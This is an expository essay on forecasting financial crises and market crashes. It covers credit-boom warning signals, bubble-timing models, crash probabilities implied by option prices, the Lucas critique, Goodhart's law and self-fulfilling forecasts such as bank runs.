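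Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found in 2012 that fast growth in bank lending predicted financial crises, but the effect was modest. A rise of one standard deviation in credit growth, roughly the difference between an average year and one in the top sixth, raised the chance of a crisis over the next five years by 2.8 percentage points. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues got almost the same result with newer data in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022).

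They then looked at what happened when credit and asset prices grew fast together. Their data cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and include 50 crises. They counted a crisis when bank shares fell by more than 30 per cent and many banks failed, or when lenders and depositors pulled their money out of banks in a panic.

A country entered the danger zone for business credit if, over the previous three years, business debt had grown by more than about 9 per cent of national output and share prices had risen by more than about 30 per cent after inflation. Those thresholds marked the fastest fifth of the sample for debt growth and the fastest third for share prices. For household credit, the thresholds were debt growth of 7.6 per cent of output and a rise of about 14 per cent in house prices. The table shows the chance that a crisis began within the next three years.

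| Growth in credit | Growth in asset prices | Business credit and share prices | Household credit and house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest fifth | Fastest third | 45% | 37% |
| Fastest fifth | Slowest third | 19% | 28% |
| Middle fifth | Fastest third | 11% | 1% |
| Middle fifth | Middle third | 8% | 3% |

When neither credit nor prices were growing unusually fast, the chance was about 7 per cent. A boom in share prices with ordinary credit growth raised it only a little, which fits Goetzmann's finding that most booms end without disaster.

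The crises were slow to arrive. A country in the danger zone had only a 13 per cent chance of a crisis within one year for business credit, and 14 per cent for household credit. When the business signal did catch a crisis, it had first appeared an average of 2.9 years earlier. That gives a regulator time to act, but she must wait years to learn whether the warning was right.

These are forecasts of banking crises, so an investor can't simply apply them to a crash in the whole stock market. The two overlap most in bank shares, and the same signals also predicted falls of more than 30 per cent in those shares. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues cite earlier work by Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong, which found that bank shares earned low average returns after fast credit growth. Low average returns are harder to reconcile with the efficient-market hypothesis than a high chance of a crash, because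 they suggest that shareholders were not compensated for the risk. They don't contradict Lucas's narrower point about a formula that gives the date of a crash.

### Would the warnings have worked at the time?

The thresholds in the table come from the full sample, so an official in 1985 could not have known them. To check how much this hindsight helped, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues recalculated the thresholds for each year from 1973 using only data up to that year. The signals were weaker but still useful. Being in the danger zone now raised the chance of a crisis by 34 percentage points for business credit, down from 38, and by 24 points for household credit, down from 30.

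The results don't depend on the 2008 crisis either. When the researchers used only data up to 2000, the business signal was about as strong, and the household signal was stronger.

Hindsight is harder to rule out in the choice of what to measure, since they designed the test after 2008, when everyone knew that mortgages and house prices had mattered. They reply that Minsky and Kindleberger had the idea decades earlier, and that other thresholds give similar results. This is a reasonable defence of the general pattern, but the figure of 45 per cent is less certain than it looks, because it counts some crises more than once. A crisis followed in 34 of 75 cases, where each case is one country in one year. Denmark supplied three of the 34, in 2005, 2006 and 2007, all before the same crisis in 2008. The household signal hardly worked in developing countries, though there were few data to test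 it on.

### False alarms and missed crises

More than half of the warnings were false alarms, and many crises came without a warning. A regulator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The last row of the table uses a looser rule, under which credit growth need only be in the top two fifths and price growth in the top two thirds.

| Warning | Times it appeared | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises it caught |
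|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either one | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Both at once | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Either one, looser rule | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

A regulator who waited for both signals would usually have been right, as in Japan in 1988 and Spain in 2005, but would have missed most crises. With the looser rule, she would have missed only nine but had 412 false alarms. Seven of the nine came soon after an earlier crisis, before credit and prices had time to boom again.

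Economic growth was close to normal in the three years after the stricter false alarms. Little would have gone wrong if regulators had ignored these alarms, so any harm would have come from the measures they took in response.

The United States was in the household danger zone every year from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. By the three-year standard, the warnings of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms, although they pointed to the right problem. An official who restricted mortgage lending in 2002 would have had to defend her decision through five years of rising house prices.

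The estimates improve when they also account for how many other countries are in the danger zone. The estimated chance of an American crisis within three years then rises from 31 per cent in 2002 to 51 per cent in 2006. Germany was far from the danger zone in 2007, but its estimated chance was 37 per cent because about a third of the other countries were in it. Germany had a crisis in 2008. These percentages rely on later data, so nobody could have known them at the time, but the growth in mortgages and house prices was public knowledge when Mishkin presented his mild simulations in 2007.

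### When is a warning worth acting on?

A warning can be wrong more often than right and still be worth acting on. Let p be the chance of a crisis, B what the country gains if the regulator acts and a crisis was coming, and C what it loses if she acts on a false alarm. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it pays on average if

pB > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

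p > C / (B + C)

If a false alarm costs as much as averting a crisis saves, she should act only when p is above 50 per cent. If a false alarm costs a quarter as much, she should act when p is above 20 per cent. The table applies the rule in reverse, showing how large C can be before acting is no longer worthwhile.

| Situation | Chance of a crisis within three years | Acting pays unless C is more than |
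|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 7% | 0.08 of B |
| Looser rule | 20% | 0.25 of B |
| United States in 2002 | 31% | 0.45 of B |
| Household warning | 37% | 0.59 of B |
| Business warning | 45% | 0.82 of B |
| United States in 2006 | 51% | 1.04 times B |
| Both warnings at once | 79% | 3.75 times B |

Lucas's driver would be foolish to swerve off the road to avoid an ordinary oncoming car, but not if the car had a 51 per cent chance of crossing into her lane.

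Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues suppose that a forceful measure, such as making banks fund much more of their lending with shareholders' money, would make a coming crisis 30 per cent less severe. If the alarm were false, the measure would cost 1 per cent of output in each of two years. They put the total cost of a crisis at 150 per cent of a year's output, because output often never returns to its earlier path. On these figures B is 45 per cent of a year's output and C is 2 per cent, so the regulator should act whenever p is above 2/47, or about 4.3 per cent.

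That is below the 7 per cent chance in normal times. If paying the cost once protected the country for three years, the measure would be worth keeping in force permanently, and nobody would need a warning. If the country had to pay again every year, the right comparison would be with the 4.0 per cent average chance of a crisis starting in a given year. Keeping the measure in force permanently would then narrowly fail to justify its cost, and a warning would help in deciding when to apply it.

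The decision to act depends heavily on B, which nobody knows well. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues say they have no rigorous estimates of how much such measures reduce the damage. The cost of a crisis is also uncertain, partly because output may be unusually high just before one, which makes the later loss look larger. If a crisis cost 15 per cent of a year's output instead of 150, B would be 4.5 per cent and the regulator should act only when p was above 31 per cent. The business and household warnings would still meet that threshold, but the looser rule would not.

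A regulator also has more choices than acting or doing nothing. She can take mild steps on a weak warning, since they do little harm if the warning is wrong, and save drastic steps for a strong one. The rule also assumes that using it doesn't change the chance of a crisis, but banks and borrowers may behave differently once they know which signals she watches.

### Models that try to date the end of a bubble

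Didier Sornette of ETH Zurich and his colleagues have tried to predict when a bubble will end. In their version of the Blanchard–Watson bubble, traders copy one another and the risk of a collapse rises as the bubble ages, so the price must grow faster and faster to keep investors in. The conflict between these traders and those who care about fundamental value also makes the price oscillate, with the oscillations getting shorter as the end approaches.

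Yan, Rebib and colleagues (2012), in *Detection of crashes and rebounds in major equity markets*, give the equation for the expected path of the price, p(t). With the letters changed slightly, it is

ln p(t) = a + b(T − t)ᵐ + c(T − t)ᵐ cos(ω ln(T − t) − φ)

T is the date when the bubble is most likely to end. The term with b gives the accelerating growth, and the term with c gives the waves. Economists call the model the log-periodic power law, because the waves are regular in the logarithm of the time left before T. If ω is about 9, each wave is half as long as the one before. After peaks in months 0, 8 and 12, the next peaks would come in months 14 and 15, converging on T in month 16. An analyst who recognised the pattern in month 12 could therefore work out T four months ahead.

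Even if the model is right, the bubble may burst before T, or it may end in slower growth with no crash. The chance of this soft ending makes it rational for investors to stay in the market.

Finding the pattern in real prices is difficult because the equation has seven adjustable numbers and share prices are noisy. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010) applied the equation to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index and found that the results depended on which stretch of data the analyst searched. Some of the patterns came before a gentle decline or even a further rise. *The 2020 Global Stock Market Crash* (2021), a study that uses the model, says it can detect only crashes that build up inside the market, not those caused by an outside shock. This limit is sensible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because its users can blame a missed crash on an outside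 shock.

Supporters say the model has a good record. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) cites several predictions that Sornette's group made in real time, and *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) still credits the model with predictive power when analysts calibrate it carefully. A few successes are weak evidence without a count of the failures, and analysts can decide after the fact whether a calibration was careful.

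Yan and colleagues ran a more systematic test on ten stock indices from the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia. They trained their method on prices up to the spring of 1999 and used it to issue 41-day alarms over roughly the next eleven years. For most of the indices, the alarms caught more crashes than random alarms covering the same amount of time would have. Simple trading strategies that followed the alarms also did better than buying and holding the index.

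But their definition of a crash was unusually weak. They counted any day when the price was higher than on any other day in the 100 days before and after. A market that peaked and then slipped by 3 per cent over the next few months would qualify. Japan's Nikkei index had seven such days during the test. The results therefore suggest that the method has some ability to spot peaks, but it could score well on this test without being able to tell a 40 per cent crash from a small fall.

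## Can option prices show how likely a crash is?

Investors price the risk of a crash every trading day when they trade options, and economists can turn these prices into a probability. The raw figure is usually too high because it includes what investors pay for protection, but a corrected version has forecast large falls in individual shares well.

### Insurance against a fall

A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike price, on a set date. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and an investor buys a one-month put with a strike price of 80. If the index ends the month at 70, the put pays her $10. If it ends above 80, she gets nothing. The put works like home insurance with a $20 deductible.

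Suppose this put costs 24 cents, and a put with a strike price of 79 costs 21 cents. An investor who buys the 80 put and sells the 79 put pays 3 cents overall. If the index ends at 79 or lower, she receives $1, and if it ends at 80 or higher, she receives nothing. If interest rates are zero and investors care only about average outcomes, 3 cents is a fair price for a dollar that arrives only in a crash when the chance of a crash is about 3 per cent.

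Economists call this figure the risk-neutral probability. With strike prices very close together, it is exactly

risk-neutral probability = (1 + interest rate) × slope of put prices

where the slope is how much the price of the put rises for each extra dollar of strike price.

### Why the raw figure is too high

Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back, because money is worth more to them after a fire. Investors likewise value a dollar more in a crash, when they have lost part of their wealth. If the true chance of a crash is p and a dollar is worth m times as much in a crash, the risk-neutral probability is

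p\* = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

With a true chance of 5 per cent and money worth twice as much in a crash, this gives 0.10/1.05, or 9.5 per cent.

| True chance of a crash | Value of a dollar in a crash | Risk-neutral probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Same as usual | 5.0% |
| 5% | Twice as much | 9.5% |
| 5% | Three times as much | 13.6% |
| 10% | Three times as much | 25.0% |

The overstatement grows in frightening times, because investors expect a crash to be deeper or have become less willing to take risks. Suppose an analyst has learned in calm years to halve the risk-neutral figure, which works well when that figure is 9.5 per cent and the true chance is 5 per cent. If the true chance then doubles to 10 per cent and m rises from two to three, the risk-neutral figure becomes 25 per cent. Halving it gives 12.5 per cent, which is too high at a time when people most want an accurate number.

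Pederzoli found in *Crash Risk in Individual Stocks* that after the 2008–2009 crisis, investors paid much more to insure single shares against crashes, while the premium on the market index stayed at its earlier level.

### An investor who holds the market

An economist needs to know m to correct the figure, but nobody can observe m. In *What is the Expected Return on the Market?* (2017), Martin proposed a way around this. He imagined an investor who keeps all her money in the S&P 500 and asked what she must believe about the market to be happy with that choice. His method allows other investors to be irrational or hold something else.

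Martin gave her logarithmic utility, which means that a dollar is worth twice as much to her when her wealth has halved. Because she holds only the index, her wealth falls exactly as much as the market does. Her probability that the index will end below a share α of today's level, S, is

P(R < α) = α[slope of put prices − (price of the put)/(αS)]

For the 80 put, this is 0.8 × (0.03 − 0.24/80), or about 2.2 per cent instead of 3. A simpler calculation gives the same answer. The put costs 24 cents and has a 3 per cent risk-neutral chance of paying, so it pays $8 on average when it pays. The index therefore averages 80 − 8 = 72 in a crash, and 0.72 × 3 per cent is about 2.2 per cent.

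Martin and Shi (2025), in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, extended the method to single shares. Their investor is more cautious, with a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1. A dollar is worth twice as much to her once the market has fallen by 29 per cent. They chose 2 because it came close to giving the best forecasts of one-year movements in the market itself. For a single share,

P(share crashes) = E\*[R² × I] / E\*[R²]

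R is the return on the market, written so that 0.7 means a fall of 30 per cent. I is 1 if the share crashes and 0 if it doesn't, and E\* is an average that uses risk-neutral probabilities. A crash in the share gets a weight of 0.49 if the market has lost 30 per cent and 1 if the market is flat.

### Why separate options are not enough

The formula requires an economist to know how the share and the market move together. Options on Apple show the risk-neutral chance that Apple crashes, and options on the S&P 500 show the same for the index, but neither shows whether the two would crash at the same time. In Martin and Shi's example, each has a risk-neutral crash probability of 5 per cent, and both columns of the table are consistent with those probabilities.

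| Outcome | Apple crashes only with the index | Apple never crashes with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Both crash | 5% | 0% |
| Only Apple crashes | 0% | 5% |
| Only the index crashes | 0% | 5% |
| Neither crashes | 95% | 90% |

Investors overpay for insurance against an Apple crash if Apple crashes only with the index, because the insurance then pays out when they most need money. They have no reason to overpay if Apple crashes only when the index doesn't. If a crash takes 30 per cent off the index and interest rates are zero, the formula puts the true chance of an Apple crash at 2.4 per cent in the left-hand column and 5.1 per cent in the right-hand one.

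Economists could work out how likely a stock is to crash if people traded options that paid only when both the stock and the market crashed, but nobody does. Martin and Shi therefore used the Fréchet–Hoeffding theorem to calculate the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with the prices of options that are traded.

Suppose options give Apple a 5 per cent risk-neutral chance of losing at least a fifth of its value next month. The economist finds the index decline that has the same risk-neutral chance, perhaps a fall of 9 per cent or more. She gets a lower bound on the true probability of an Apple crash by assuming that Apple crashes exactly when the index falls that far, and an upper bound by assuming that it crashes exactly when the index has its best 5 per cent of outcomes. If the investor who holds the market is a good guide, the true probability lies between these bounds, however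 Apple and the index are related.

The lower bound should be closer to the truth, because most shares fall when the market falls. It is exactly right if a share's worst outcomes coincide with the market's, even if the two move differently the rest of the time. The upper bound is exactly right only for a share that always moves against the market. That can't be true of every share, since the market return is an average of the returns on its shares.

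### How well did the forecasts do?

Martin and Shi tested the bounds on companies in the S&P 500 from 1996 to 2022, with more than 155,000 monthly observations for each forecast period. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 10, 20 or 30 per cent between the start and end of a period of one, three, six or twelve months, so a share that fell by half and recovered before the end did not count. The table gives the averages for falls of at least 20 per cent.

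| Period | Actually crashed | Lower bound | Risk-neutral probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.1% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| 3 months | 6.9% | 7.3% | 11.3% | 14.4% |
| 6 months | 11.0% | 10.2% | 17.4% | 23.4% |
| 12 months | 15.2% | 12.3% | 23.6% | 34.0% |

A forecast can be right on average and still fail to separate risky shares from safe ones. Martin and Shi therefore regressed actual crashes on the forecasts. If a forecast is accurate, the slope should be one, meaning that crashes become one percentage point more common for each percentage point the forecast rises. Across the twelve combinations of size and period, the slope for the lower bound was between 0.92 and 1.15, and never significantly different from one. The slope was between 0.56 and 0.88 for the risk-neutral probability, and between 0.35 and 0.75 for the upper bound.

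The lower bound explained only 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in crashes, but even knowing each share's true probability of crashing would leave most of it unexplained. If half of all shares had a 2 per cent chance of crashing and half had a 10 per cent chance, an economist who knew which were which would explain about 3 per cent of the variation.

The forecasts were weaker on timing over long periods. When Martin and Shi compared each company only with its own average, the slope for 20 per cent falls was 0.78 over one month but 0.25 over a year. The one-year forecast is therefore good for identifying which companies are risky, but much less good for detecting when a company has become riskier than usual.

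### Why the machine-learning models did worse

A harder test is to forecast each crash using only earlier data. Martin and Shi compared the lower bound, exactly as it came from the formula, with machine-learning models that could combine 15 characteristics of each company, including its size, debts, past returns, volatility and how heavily investors were selling it short. The models could also use the risk-neutral probability and the lower bound itself. The models used methods such as the elastic net, which shrinks the weight on predictors that add little.

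The lower bound alone forecast 20 per cent falls better than these models over all four periods. It also beat larger models that included the squares of the characteristics and every combination of two. When Martin and Shi fitted such a large set of predictors to the whole sample at once, it explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in one-year crashes, twice as much as the lower bound, but the closer fit did not improve forecasts.

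The main reason was the financial crisis. Risk-neutral probabilities were very high in 2008, and so many shares crashed that the probabilities looked accurate. Models fitted to those years gave these probabilities more weight and went on predicting crashes after the danger had passed. Suppose option prices imply a 25 per cent chance of a crash, and in the crisis a quarter of shares do crash. A model fitted to that year will predict a 25 per cent chance the next time option prices imply one, even if the true chance is now only 10 per cent. Martin and Shi call this "crying wolf", and it was worst in the models that used only the latest three years of data.

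The link between option prices and crashes is a reduced-form relationship, since option prices reflect both the chance of a crash and investors' fear of one. The link can therefore shift even when policy doesn't change. Martin and Shi's correction did better because it uses today's option prices to calculate the adjustment, instead of assuming it will be the same as in the past.

Their test used some hindsight, because they chose a risk aversion of 2 using market data from the whole period. This probably matters little, since they did not tune it to crashes in individual shares. The lower bound's advantage over the raw risk-neutral probability was less certain for one-year forecasts, where it could have been due to chance.

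### From single shares to the whole market

These results concern single shares, while Lucas wrote about sudden falls in asset values in general. About 2 per cent of the monthly observations ended in a 20 per cent fall, which gives roughly 3,000 crashes, though many came in the same few months and so are not independent. If the whole market falls that far in a month only once in fifty years, the same 27 years of data will probably contain one such crash or none.

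Data from other countries are of limited help because few countries have long records of option prices and their markets tend to crash together. Martin's formula for the index has a stronger theoretical basis than the bounds for Apple because it avoids the problem of how a share and the market move together, but economists can't test it nearly as well. The success with single shares is indirect evidence for the formula, since both methods rely on the same kind of investor.

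DeSimone (2025), in *Tomorrow's Crash Risk*, found that the prices of index puts that expire in one day help predict extreme falls the next day. The paper comes from OptionMetrics, which sells option data. A one-day warning would also be of little use to a regulator.

Martin and Shi also averaged their crash probabilities across the shares in each industry, and suggested using the average for banks as an up-to-date measure of danger to the banking system. But an average of 10 per cent a year could mean that one bank in ten crashes every year, or that all of them crash together once in ten years. Only the second would be a financial crisis, and the prices of options on individual banks don't show which of the two the average reflects.

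### A probability without a date

Markets can be efficient even if option prices show how likely a crash is, because investors who know the probability will still hold a share whose likely gains make up for the risk. Martin and Shi found weak evidence for this. Shares with a higher crash probability earned higher average returns over the following year, but over shorter periods the difference could have been due to chance. If a high crash probability were a sign that shares were overpriced, those shares should have earned lower returns.

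The 1987 crash shows how little such a warning can reveal about timing. In *The Crash of '87*, Bates (1991) studied options on S&P 500 futures and found that puts protecting against a large fall became unusually expensive in the year before the October crash. Between October 1986 and August 1987, their prices implied that investors feared a crash. But Bates found no strong fear of one in the last two months before the market fell by a fifth in a day.

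Martin points out that option prices soared only as the market collapsed. Anyone who sold shares in response missed a 23 per cent return over the following year.

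## Does a warning keep working once people act on it?

A crisis signal may have a worse record once regulators start using it, either because they prevent some crises or because lenders find ways around it. This is Lucas's 1976 critique applied to warnings. His 2009 argument concerns a different case, a forecast that traders can profit from.

### Are Lucas's two claims one argument?

The Lucas critique and the claim that predictions can change what they predict both involve people responding to information, but they are different claims. The households in Lucas's spending example change their behaviour because their income follows a new pattern, and they would do so even if no economist had ever published a forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) places the problem of predictions that change what they predict at the heart of the Lucas critique,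 but the connection is looser than that.

The Lucas critique matters when ordinary households and firms change their decision rules after a policy change, whereas the 2009 argument requires only that enough traders have money and want to avoid a loss they can see coming.

Suppose every household spends 90 per cent of its take-home pay, whatever the government does. A model that uses this figure would predict spending correctly under any income tax, so the Lucas critique would not matter for spending. But share traders in the same economy would still sell as soon as a trusted formula predicted a crash.

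A public forecast of falling house prices can keep working after people hear it. Karl Case and Robert Shiller found in 1989, using data from four American cities, that a change in house prices tended to continue the next year, at a quarter to a half of its size. Traders can't easily remove this pattern, because houses are slow and expensive to trade and almost impossible to sell short. But the Lucas critique still applies to home buyers, who will hurry to buy if they know that a tax break ends in March.

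### A signal that looks worse because it worked

Fast growth in business credit and share prices preceded a crisis 45 per cent of the time in Greenwood and colleagues' data. Those data end in 2016, before any regulator could have used this growth as a warning.

Suppose regulators now act on every warning and halve the risk. Crises will follow only 22 or 23 of every 100 warnings, instead of 45. An economist who looks only at this record will conclude that the signal has become half as good, and may advise regulators to ignore it. If they take her advice, the chance of a crisis after a warning returns to 45 per cent.

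The record could also get worse for less welcome reasons. The 45 per cent may have been partly luck, or lenders may have learned to avoid triggering a warning. If banks know that household debt growth of 7.6 per cent of national output can lead to a warning and tighter rules, they might stop at 7.5 per cent and leave further lending to firms that the statistics don't cover.

An economist can look at what else has changed to tell these explanations apart.

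| Why fewer crises follow a warning | Large price falls after a warning | Bank failures when prices do fall | Crises without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators made banks stronger | As common as before | Less common | No change |
| Regulators slowed the boom | Less common | No change | No change |
| The signal was never that good | Less common | No change | No change |
| Lenders avoid setting it off | Less common | No change | More common |

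The table can't distinguish a boom that regulators slowed from one that was never dangerous. To tell them apart, the economist has to check whether lending slowed soon after the new rules took effect, and whether it slowed most at the banks the rules covered.

She could also compare the warnings that regulators acted on with those they ignored, but regulators tend to act when they are most worried. Suppose the chance of a crisis without any action is 60 per cent in the cases that worry them and 30 per cent in the others. If their measures halve the risk in the worrying cases, crises will be equally common in both groups and the measures will look useless. A fairer comparison would use cases where something unrelated to the danger determined whether regulators acted, such as a lack of legal power to restrict mortgages.

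Even in a fair comparison, she would need about 70 independent warnings of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 45 to 22.5 per cent. The business signal appeared only 75 times in the whole sample, sometimes more than once in the same boom.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made a related point in a 1975 paper for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

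Goodhart was writing about control of the money supply. Economists had found a fairly stable relationship between how much money people in Britain held, their incomes and interest rates, which suggested that the Bank of England could slow the growth of money by raising interest rates. In 1971 the Bank abolished its limits on bank lending and planned to rely on interest rates instead. Banks then competed for deposits by paying more interest on them, so higher rates gave people little reason to hold less money. The broad money supply grew by around a quarter in both 1972 and 1973, much faster than the old relationship implied.

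The best-known version of Goodhart's law is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own remark was narrower and concerned statistical relationships that a central bank tries to exploit. His example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the Bank of England freed commercial banks to compete just as it began to rely on the relationship.

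Goodhart's rule of thumb, drawn from experience, was that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Lucas explained why such relationships change. A relationship can also disappear from the data because the policy worked, as when a central bank keeps inflation so steady that the Phillips curve looks flat.

### Can a public forecast still come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast makes it wrong because people react to it. Two 1954 papers, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts, showed that this is not always true. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a forecast that will still be right after they do.

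Suppose the chance of a crisis is 45 per cent if nobody expects one, and that regulators do more when the published forecast, p, is higher:

actual chance = 0.45 − 0.5p

If the forecaster publishes a 45 per cent chance of a crash, regulators act on it and the actual chance drops to 22.5 per cent. If she publishes 22.5 per cent, they do less and the actual chance is about 34 per cent. But if she publishes 30 per cent, the actual chance is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30, so her forecast is right.

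Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use a drawing in *Performative Prediction* to explain why some forecast will still be correct after people react to it, provided their reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct anywhere on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. A line across the square shows the outcome that each forecast produces. If the line can be drawn from the left side to the right without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal.

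Now suppose regulators do nothing when the forecast is below 30 per cent, and halve the risk when it is 30 per cent or more. A forecast below 30 per cent leaves the actual chance at 45 per cent, and any other forecast cuts it to 22.5 per cent, so no forecast is correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's objection that people's reactions are rarely continuous, which would mean the theorem rarely applies.

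Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing her forecast partly at random. In the last example, she could announce 30 per cent two-thirds of the time and 29.9 per cent otherwise. Regulators would act only when she announced 30 per cent, so the actual chance would average 30 per cent. Taken together, her forecasts of about 30 per cent would match the frequency of crises. But the forecasts would be nearly useless, because the danger is twice as high when she announces the slightly lower number. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

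Forecasting remains difficult even when people react smoothly to the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how far they believe her. A correct forecast may therefore exist that no one can find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

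*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a forecaster may also prefer an incorrect forecast, even when she is paid only for accuracy. In the example with smooth reactions, her average squared error is 0.210 if she announces the correct 30 per cent. If she announces 35 per cent, the stronger warning lowers the actual chance of a crisis to 27.5 per cent, but her average squared error falls to 0.205 because unlikely events are easier to forecast.

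The theorem doesn't contradict Lucas's argument about crashes. Suppose investors fully trust a forecast that a share index, now at 100, will stand at 70 next Monday. The index falls to 70 today and is still there on Monday, so the forecast comes true. But if they trust a forecast that the index will fall by 30 per cent during Monday, the forecast fails because the fall happens today instead. A trusted forecast of Monday's fall can come true only if it predicts a fall of about zero, which is no use as a warning.

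### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 how fear of a bank run can bring down a sound bank. In Diamond's later example, 100 people each deposit $1. The bank's loans pay $2 per dollar lent if it holds them for two years, but only $1 if it sells them after one. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after a year.

If only the 25 people who need money early withdraw it, the bank pays them a total of $32. The other $68 of loans grow to $136, which gives the remaining 75 people $1.81 each, so they are better off waiting. But if everyone tries to withdraw after a year, the bank can raise only $100, which runs out after 78 people are paid. The other 22 get nothing.

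Waiting is worthwhile only if no more than 56 people withdraw early. If a trusted forecast rises from 56 withdrawals to 57, the actual number jumps from 25 to 100. This breaks the continuity condition, so the theorem no longer guarantees a correct forecast. Two forecasts, 25 and 100, are still correct because depositors move the outcome towards the forecast, whereas the regulators with the 30 per cent threshold moved it away. A forecaster whom everyone trusts would determine whether the bank survives by what she announces.

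Palacio-Vera separates these two kinds of reaction. Drivers who hear of a traffic jam take another road, while depositors who expect others to withdraw their money withdraw their own. Palacio-Vera finds that if nearly everyone copies what they expect others to do, the forecaster's main problem is whether people believe her.

In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, after the bank announced losses and a plan to raise money. Unlike the bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model, it was already in trouble, so the run was only partly self-fulfilling.

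Diamond and Dybvig's remedy was deposit insurance. Insured depositors will get their money back whatever others do, so even a false warning gives them no reason to run. Most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, however, were above the insured limit.

### What happens to published predictors of returns

The best evidence on how investors react to published forecasts concerns individual shares. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) examines 97 characteristics that researchers had found to predict which shares would do better than others. It compares the profit from trading on each one during the years the original study covered, between the end of that study's data and its publication, and after publication.

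Profits were 26 per cent lower in the middle period and 58 per cent lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 10 per cent a year would earn 7.4 per cent in the middle period and 4.2 per cent after publication. Few investors could have known of the research in the middle period, so McLean and Pontiff treated the 26 per cent as the most that luck and selective reporting in the original studies could explain. They attributed the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who had learned of the research and traded on it. Profits fell less in shares that were risky or expensive to trade, which fits this explanation.

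Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller (2020) examined 241 predictors of stock returns in 39 countries and found that profits from trading on them fell reliably after publication only in the United States. The predictors were also profitable abroad, which suggests that the original results were not mere luck. But Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang (2020) tested 452 predictors and found that 65 per cent failed a standard test of significance once very small companies were given less weight. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann (2022) reproduced nearly all of the predictors that the original papers had clearly shown to be significant, so the disagreement depends largely on which predictors and companies a researcher includes.

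Chen and Zimmermann, working with Alejandro Lopez-Lira, had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios for any that would have predicted returns. The ratios it found later lost about half their predictive power, much as the published predictors did. Hardly anyone could have read about these ratios in a journal, so McLean and Pontiff may have attributed too much of the published predictors' decline to publication.

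These results give some support to the mechanism behind Lucas's 2009 claim, since profits shrank in the country where trading is easiest. But the profits shrank over years and did not disappear. The predictors offer a small average gain across many shares, and a trader who follows one can lose money for a long time. A trusted date for a crash would offer a much larger and quicker profit, so investors would probably act on it much faster.

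### How official bodies word their warnings

Central banks avoid giving dates for crashes. One approach is to estimate growth-at-risk, usually defined as the rate that economic growth has only a 5 per cent chance of falling below. An economist might expect growth of 2 per cent next year, with a growth-at-risk of −1 per cent. If credit conditions worsen, she might lower her central forecast only to 1.5 per cent but her growth-at-risk to −4 per cent.

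Economists estimate this risk with quantile regression. An ordinary regression fits a line to the average outcome, while a quantile regression can fit one that 5 per cent of outcomes fall below. Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone applied the method to American data in *Vulnerable Growth* (2019) and found that when financial conditions worsened, the bad outcomes became much worse but the good ones hardly changed. In related work, Adrian and others found that easy financial conditions go with less risk in the near future but more risk later, especially during a credit boom.

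In data from 13 advanced economies, Mikkel Plagborg-Møller, Lucrezia Reichlin and colleagues (2020) found that financial variables did little to predict the risk of very bad growth beyond their effect on average growth. Growth-at-risk is also open to Lucas's 1976 critique. If regulators start to act whenever the figure gets worse, the worst outcomes should become milder and the old estimates will exaggerate the danger.

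Other official warnings contain no probability. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, names several vulnerabilities without saying when they might cause trouble. One is borrowing by the large cloud companies that are building data centres for artificial intelligence. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank put these companies' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion, and warned that they "could come under strain" if people came to expect less revenue from AI. It added that in a severe shock, investors who lost money on shares might also have to sell government bonds.

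These are conditional forecasts, and an investor who believed them would still not know which week to sell. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that the Bank also said recent events "heighten the risk that multiple vulnerabilities crystallise simultaneously". Those events included disruption to energy markets, doubts about government debt and swings in investors' expectations of AI profits.

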